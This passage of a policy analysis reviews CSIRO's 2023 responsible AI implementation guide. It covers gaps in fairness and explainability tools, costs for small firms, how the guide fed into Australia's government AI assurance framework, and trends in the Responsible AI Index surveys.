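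Some choices are easier to justify than others, even when there is no single correct answer, but the guide has little on how to identify them. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, reviewed five approaches, including a weighted score similar to the guide's price. They found that the weights can be subjective and that choosing what to score may be beyond an organisation's capability. Another approach, borrowed from medical ethics, has six conditions for putting one principle ahead of another, including that no morally better alternative exists and that the organisation overrides the other principle as little as possible. The bank would then have to check, for instance, whether better data on group B could narrow the gap before it accepted more defaults. Sanderson and colleagues also want organisations to document and justify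 each trade-off. The guide recommends a register of decisions that could serve this purpose, but it lists the register under transparency and does not connect it to the choice between objectives.

### Gaps in the tools

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that almost all software for explaining AI decisions is made for developers. A loan officer or a rejected applicant would struggle to use it. They also acknowledge that fairness tools mostly compare group averages and neglect individual fairness, which concerns whether similar people get similar results. The invented bank could have identical error rates in both groups and still treat two nearly identical applicants differently.

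Feature-importance explanations, a popular kind, rank the inputs that most influence a model's predictions. Reid and colleagues call them "commonly misleading". Inputs often overlap, so if a bank removes income from its model, occupation may become more important. An input can also predict an outcome without causing it. If people with several credit cards tend to repay, getting another card will not necessarily make someone a safer borrower. Giving a rejected applicant useful advice is an unsolved problem for similar reasons. A better-paid job would raise the applicant's income but reset their time with an employer, which the model might count against them.

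Small samples also make measured gaps between groups less reliable, and the guide notes that monitoring tools tend not to account for this. With 100 applicants in each group, the margin of error around the bank's 16-point gap is about 14 points. A small lender could easily miss a real problem or try to correct one that does not exist.

The methods for generative AI, which produces text or images, were the least mature. The fairness corrections in the guide work on systems that sort cases or predict numbers. A chatbot that writes to borrowers may treat them unequally through its tone or advice, which approval rates don't measure. Methods for measuring bias in language and automatically moderating a system's output were still developing, and users could defeat watermarks on AI-generated content by editing it. The guide covers some risks of chatbots, such as false answers that look credible,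 but its most detailed advice is for systems like the invented bank's. This made it less useful to the many businesses that were just starting to use chatbots.

### Costs, priorities and small firms

The guide does not estimate how much money or staff time any of the 26 practices requires, and it does not rank them. Reid and colleagues call staff training "foundational" and point out that not every use of AI needs a process for challenging decisions, but a firm that could adopt only five of the practices would have to work out for itself which to choose.

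The guide includes no case study of a business that adopted the practices, and no comparison of firms with and without them. Its conclusion refers to practices "known to be effective", and CSIRO called them "simple but effective" in its announcement, but the guide reports no results to support this. Many of the practices seem sensible. A pilot study, for example, exposes fewer people to a faulty system than a full launch does. Others are less certain to work. In one of the guide's examples, England's exam regulator held public consultations before introducing a grading algorithm in 2020, but the system still proved unfit for purpose.

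The lack of costs and priorities matters most for small and medium-sized firms, which the conclusion names as part of the intended audience. Reid and colleagues caution that guidance from other organisations may be meant for firms with ethics boards or research teams, which a smaller firm lacks. Their own advice has a similar problem, because it refers to a board, an AI governance committee, system owners and data scientists, and in a firm of ten people one manager may do most of these jobs. That manager could still set objectives and run a pilot, but would have no separate body inside the firm to answer to. An external audit could provide that oversight, but the guide does not estimate its cost. The disclaimer also tells readers not to act on the guide without expert advice, which a small firm may not be able to afford.

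Reid and colleagues expected particular tools to become outdated quickly but many practices to outlast them. They therefore advise organisations to invest in culture and governance until responsible AI becomes routine, whatever software they use. This is a good response to the objection that the catalogue would age, because the bank will still need someone to choose and explain its cutoffs after it replaces its fairness software. It is a weaker response to concerns about staff time and effectiveness, because building a culture also takes staff time, and the guide has no evidence on which of the 26 practices would help most.

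## How the reports were received and whether business practice changed

Governments made the clearest use of the guide. In June 2024 they drew on it for a common approach to checking their own AI systems. Business managers reported more safeguards in 2025 than in late 2022, but part of that rise comes from a change in the survey's sample, and none of the surveys can isolate the guide's effect.

### Launches and press coverage

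CSIRO announced the Momentum report on 14 March 2023, and Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, launched it and called it timely. The minister's announcement, *Looking to AI to drive business growth*, stated that most respondents needed at least four AI providers for a project. The survey had found an average of four, which does not show that most respondents needed at least that many.

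Two days later the centre launched the Responsible AI Network, which offers businesses coaching from experts in fields such as law and standards. Sinar Daily, a Malaysian news site, covered the launch and attributed the average revenue figure of $361,315 to a survey of 200 people, although at most 70 buyers had supplied the estimates behind that average.

Trade coverage of the guide in June stayed close to the press release. IDM's *Guide on How to Implement Responsible AI* reproduced the release almost word for word, and iTnews' *Many Australian businesses stuck in building responsible AI programs* repeated the release's misreading of the 24 per cent figure. Bushell-Embling (2023), in *CSIRO publishes report on ethical use of AI*, summarised the recommended practices and cited the same research. This coverage brought the guide to IT managers' attention but does not show that the advice worked.

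The minister's office later repeated the misreading of the survey in a stronger form. In the 2024 index, agreement with the eight favourable statements about AI averaged 78 per cent, and use of eight selected practices averaged 29 per cent. The Minister for Industry and Science's *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption* reported these figures as 78 per cent of businesses believing they used AI responsibly and being correct "in only 29 per cent of cases". Fifth Quadrant had asked managers what their organisations did, but had not checked which businesses' beliefs were correct.

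### What governments took from the guide

The Australian Government published the *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government*, agreed with the states and territories, on 21 June 2024. Assurance here means the checks by which a government can show that its use of AI is lawful, safe and working as expected. The framework groups 27 practices under the eight ethics principles, much as the guide groups its 26. The governments drew extensively on their own existing practices and list the guide among six publications they also used.

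Several practices are close matches:

| The guide (2023) | The national framework (2024) |
|---|---|
| Elicit potential impacts | Consult with stakeholders |
| Incorporate diversity | Incorporate diverse perspectives |
| Contextualise fairness | Define fairness in context |
| Minimise the collection of personal information | Minimise and protect personal information |
| Conduct pilot studies | Conduct pilot studies |
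| Monitor and evaluate continuously | Monitor and evaluate |
| Establish roles and responsibilities | Establish clear roles and responsibilities |

The resemblance suggests borrowing but does not prove it for any single practice, since piloting and monitoring are common advice and the governments had five other publications to draw on. Gradient Institute's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* describes the institute's contributions as "key". That is a generous description of one publication in a list of six, although the framework also recommends a paper on algorithmic bias that the institute wrote with the Australian Human Rights Commission and others.

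The governments left out most of the guide's technical advice. The guide has separate practices for measuring and reducing unfairness, but the framework contains only a remark that audits for unfair bias "may assist". It offers no choice of fairness measures and no method for weighing fairness against other aims. The 27 practices also omit independent external audits and staff incentives, although the framework includes external review bodies as an option for high-risk uses.

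The framework usefully adds that agencies should consider whether they need AI at all, keep a register of its uses, purposes and limitations, and be ready to switch a system off quickly. It also has a section on procurement, which none of the guide's practices covered. It advises agencies to consider asking for proof of performance testing throughout a system's life, and to check whether the vendor could support an investigation if something went wrong.

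Most of the practices are things governments "should" do. Four use the firmer "will", and these are about complying with laws that governments already had to obey, on human rights, discrimination, privacy and administrative decisions.

### The guidance that followed

The centre left CSIRO on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*. The May 2024 budget had provided $21.6 million over four years for a reshaped centre and an advisory body, both inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, according to iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024).

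In September 2024 the government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, ten guardrails for all organisations in the AI supply chain. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) lists their subjects: accountability, risk management, data governance, testing and monitoring, human oversight, transparency, contestability, supply chain transparency, compliance records and stakeholder engagement. The guide already covered most of these topics, but the supply chain guardrail gave more prominence to AI bought from suppliers.

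In October 2025, after about 13 months, the centre replaced the guardrails with the Guidance for AI Adoption, which has six essential practices, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. Fifth Quadrant considers the new guidance more prescriptive, with more emphasis on reviewing systems after launch. A firm that based its policies on the guide in June 2023 would therefore have faced two new sets of official guidance within 28 months. It may not have needed to change its work much, but matching old policies to new headings takes time that a small firm may not have.

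### Guidance or binding rules

The Australian Government opened a consultation on safe and responsible AI in 2023. The Minister for Industry and Science's *Safe and responsible AI* introduced a discussion paper on possible gaps in existing rules and ways to fill them. By mid-2024 the government had reported strong public support for rules that vary with risk and was considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses.

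Steve Nuttall, a director of Fifth Quadrant, wanted guardrails with consequences for breaching them. In iTnews' *CEOs play a pivotal role in an effective responsible AI strategy*, he said that Microsoft had tested ChatGPT on a hundred million people without clearly understanding the consequences, and would probably have acted differently under real regulation. ChatGPT is OpenAI's product, though Microsoft was a major investor. Nuttall also called the fear that responsible AI slows innovation unfounded, because more mature organisations believed it gave them a competitive advantage. That argument is in tension with his call for rules, because if responsible practice reliably gave companies an advantage, they would have a reason to adopt it without a legal duty. The evidence for that advantage is the opinion of managers whose organisations already scored well.

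Stela Solar, the centre's head in 2023, made a commercial case for guidance. She told iTnews that AI without proper checks could significantly damage a company's reputation and customer loyalty. On this view, companies already have a motive to act and mainly need to know how. *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, on the government's business website, also presents responsible AI as a strategic advantage and encourages smaller firms to start with modest steps.

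Solar's argument works best when customers can see the harm. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may notice and complain, but an applicant rejected by a biased lending system may never learn that the system was biased, or even that the lender used one. Concern for reputation then gives the lender little reason to look for the problem, which strengthens the case for a binding duty. The lender would still need guidance, because a duty to test for unfairness does not settle which measure of fairness to use.

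A duty also needs enforcement. Since February 2025, federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that a study led by University of Sydney researchers found many of these statements were hard to find or had little useful information.

The government had meanwhile dropped a planned source of outside scrutiny. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported in December that the department would not set up the advisory body funded in the 2024 budget. The government published its first National AI Plan the same month. The consultancy EY described it as closer to a letter of intent than a comprehensive strategy, though the plan includes commitments to robust legal frameworks and an AI Safety Institute.

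### The index as a test of policy

Officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told the minister in a brief on the 2022 Responsible AI Index, dated 17 March 2023, that they would use the index as "a measure of success" for existing and new policies.

The average score on the Responsible AI Index was 62 out of 100 in 2022, 44 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. The large drop between 2022 and 2024 comes from a new method. Managers' ratings of their own organisations made up three quarters of the 2022 score. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) bases the score entirely on a list of practices, with two points for each one in place and one for each one planned.

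The new method still gives a lot of credit for intentions. In 2025 an organisation that had none of the 45 listed practices in place, but planned to introduce them all, would have scored 50. That is enough for the second-highest band, "Implementing", where Fifth Quadrant describes organisations as having solid frameworks.

The 2024 and 2025 scores are easier to compare. Fifth Quadrant surveyed 413 organisations in the first year and 418 in the second, and a one-point change between samples of that size could easily be chance. The list also grew from 38 practices to 45. Based on the published percentages, organisations had an average of about 12 practices in place in 2024 and 14.4 in 2025, or roughly 32 per cent of the list both times. By the department's own measure, responsible practice did not change in the year the Voluntary AI Safety Standard appeared.

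The department also became more closely involved in the measure. The National AI Centre, which has been part of the department since July 2024, sponsored the 2024 and 2025 editions. Fifth Quadrant then revised the 2025 list to match the department's new standard. The score stayed flat, so there is little sign that this made the results look better. Still, the department should at least keep the questions the same if it pays for the survey and judges its policies by it.

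### Answers to the same questions

Some questions did stay nearly the same. The table gives the percentage of organisations that reported each action.

| Action | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed risks and opportunities for human rights | 29 | 22 | 22 | 25 |
| Developed materials explaining AI inputs and decisions | 27 | 26 | 39 | 42 |
| Monitored outcomes for customers or employees | 30 | 25 | 25 | 32 |
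| Set up recourse mechanisms | – | 23 | 30 | 30 |
| Engaged business leadership on responsible AI | 28 | 23 | 25 | 28 |
| Sourced legal advice on liability | 25 | 23 | 35 | 34 |
| Reviewed global best practices | 30 | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| Hired a more diverse workforce | 24 | 18 | 28 | 26 |

All eight rose between 2022 and 2025, by an average of 7.5 points. The increases in explanatory materials and legal advice are too large to be chance, but those for human rights, leadership and best practices could be. The record looks weaker when measured from 2021, because human rights assessments and reviews of best practice were still below their 2021 levels in 2025, and leadership engagement had only returned to its 2021 level.

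The change of sample explains part of the rise. In 2022, about 11 per cent of the organisations only intended to start using AI within a year, and Fifth Quadrant excluded such organisations from 2024 onwards. This exclusion and growing adoption raised the share of AI users in the sample from about 66 per cent in 2022 to 84 per cent in 2025. For example, 28 per cent of AI users reported having a recourse mechanism in 2022, compared with 23 per cent of the whole sample, which implies about 13 per cent among non-users. If the 2022 sample had had the same share of AI users as the 2025 sample, the overall figure would have been nearly 26 per cent. The new sample therefore accounts for roughly three of the seven percentage points by which recourse rose.

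The remaining improvement has many possible causes. ChatGPT was released just after the 2022 survey and made AI a concern for many more managers, and governments issued several kinds of guidance. When Fifth Quadrant asked organisations in 2025 which standards and guidelines they had in place, the guide was not on the list, so the survey did not measure how many had used it. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare similar firms that did and did not use it.

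Managers' opinions of their own organisations hardly changed. Average agreement with the eight statements was 82 per cent in the 2022 summary, 78 per cent in 2024 and 80 per cent in 2025. The slides attached to the brief from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources have lower figures for 2022, averaging 79 per cent, so the direction of the change is uncertain.

The published gap between belief and action narrowed from 58 points in 2022 to 49 in 2024, but this does not show a trend because Fifth Quadrant matched seven of the eight statements with different actions for the later figure. Only the action for contestability stayed the same.

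The 2025 survey tests that principle better. In it, 80 per cent agreed that they had a timely process for challenging their AI, but only 36 per cent had developed a formal process for challenging its decisions. Even if every organisation not yet using AI agreed with the statement, about a third of AI users must have claimed a timely process without reporting a formal one. Some may handle complaints informally, but customers would find an informal process harder to discover and use.

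### Principles on paper and bought-in systems

In 2025, 46 per cent of organisations said they had the AI Ethics Principles in place, and 33 per cent said the same of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. It is unclear what they meant by "in place". Only 25 per cent had clearly designated roles for the responsible use of AI, so at least 21 per cent of organisations claimed to have the principles in place without taking this basic step towards accountability.

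Organisations were weakest at checking suppliers. In total, 67 per cent used AI systems from outside vendors, up from 62 per cent in 2024, but only 21 per cent had assessed a vendor's performance claims, so more than two-thirds of buyers had not. The guide had warned that organisations remain responsible for the systems they buy. Among the 50 highest-scoring organisations, half had assessed vendors' claims.

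Newer data come from an online version of the index that nearly 250 organisations chose to complete. They averaged 44 out of 100, close to the 2025 survey's 43, which Fifth Quadrant took as a sign that the online result fairly reflects the national picture. The detailed results do not support that, and the online group selected itself. In that group, 31 per cent were in the lowest band and 21 per cent in the highest, compared with 17 and 12 per cent in the survey. Leadership engagement was 53 per cent, compared with 28 in the survey, and recourse mechanisms were at 21 per cent, compared with 30.

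The National AI Centre commissions a monthly survey of at least 400 owners and decision-makers at small and medium-sized firms, weighted to match the national mix of businesses. Saadeldin (2026) reported in *AI adoption insights* that 43 per cent of firms were using AI to some extent between December 2025 and February 2026. About half of those firms checked AI outputs before they affected customers. Far fewer told customers about their use of AI or gave them a formal way to raise concerns.

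Among the firms not adopting AI, about 65 per cent distrusted its decisions or strongly preferred human control. This gives some support to the centre's view that trust is an obstacle, although Solar had stressed customers' trust in businesses, while these answers concern business owners' trust in AI. Of the non-adopters, 54 per cent also said that AI was not relevant to their business, which better safeguards would do little to change.
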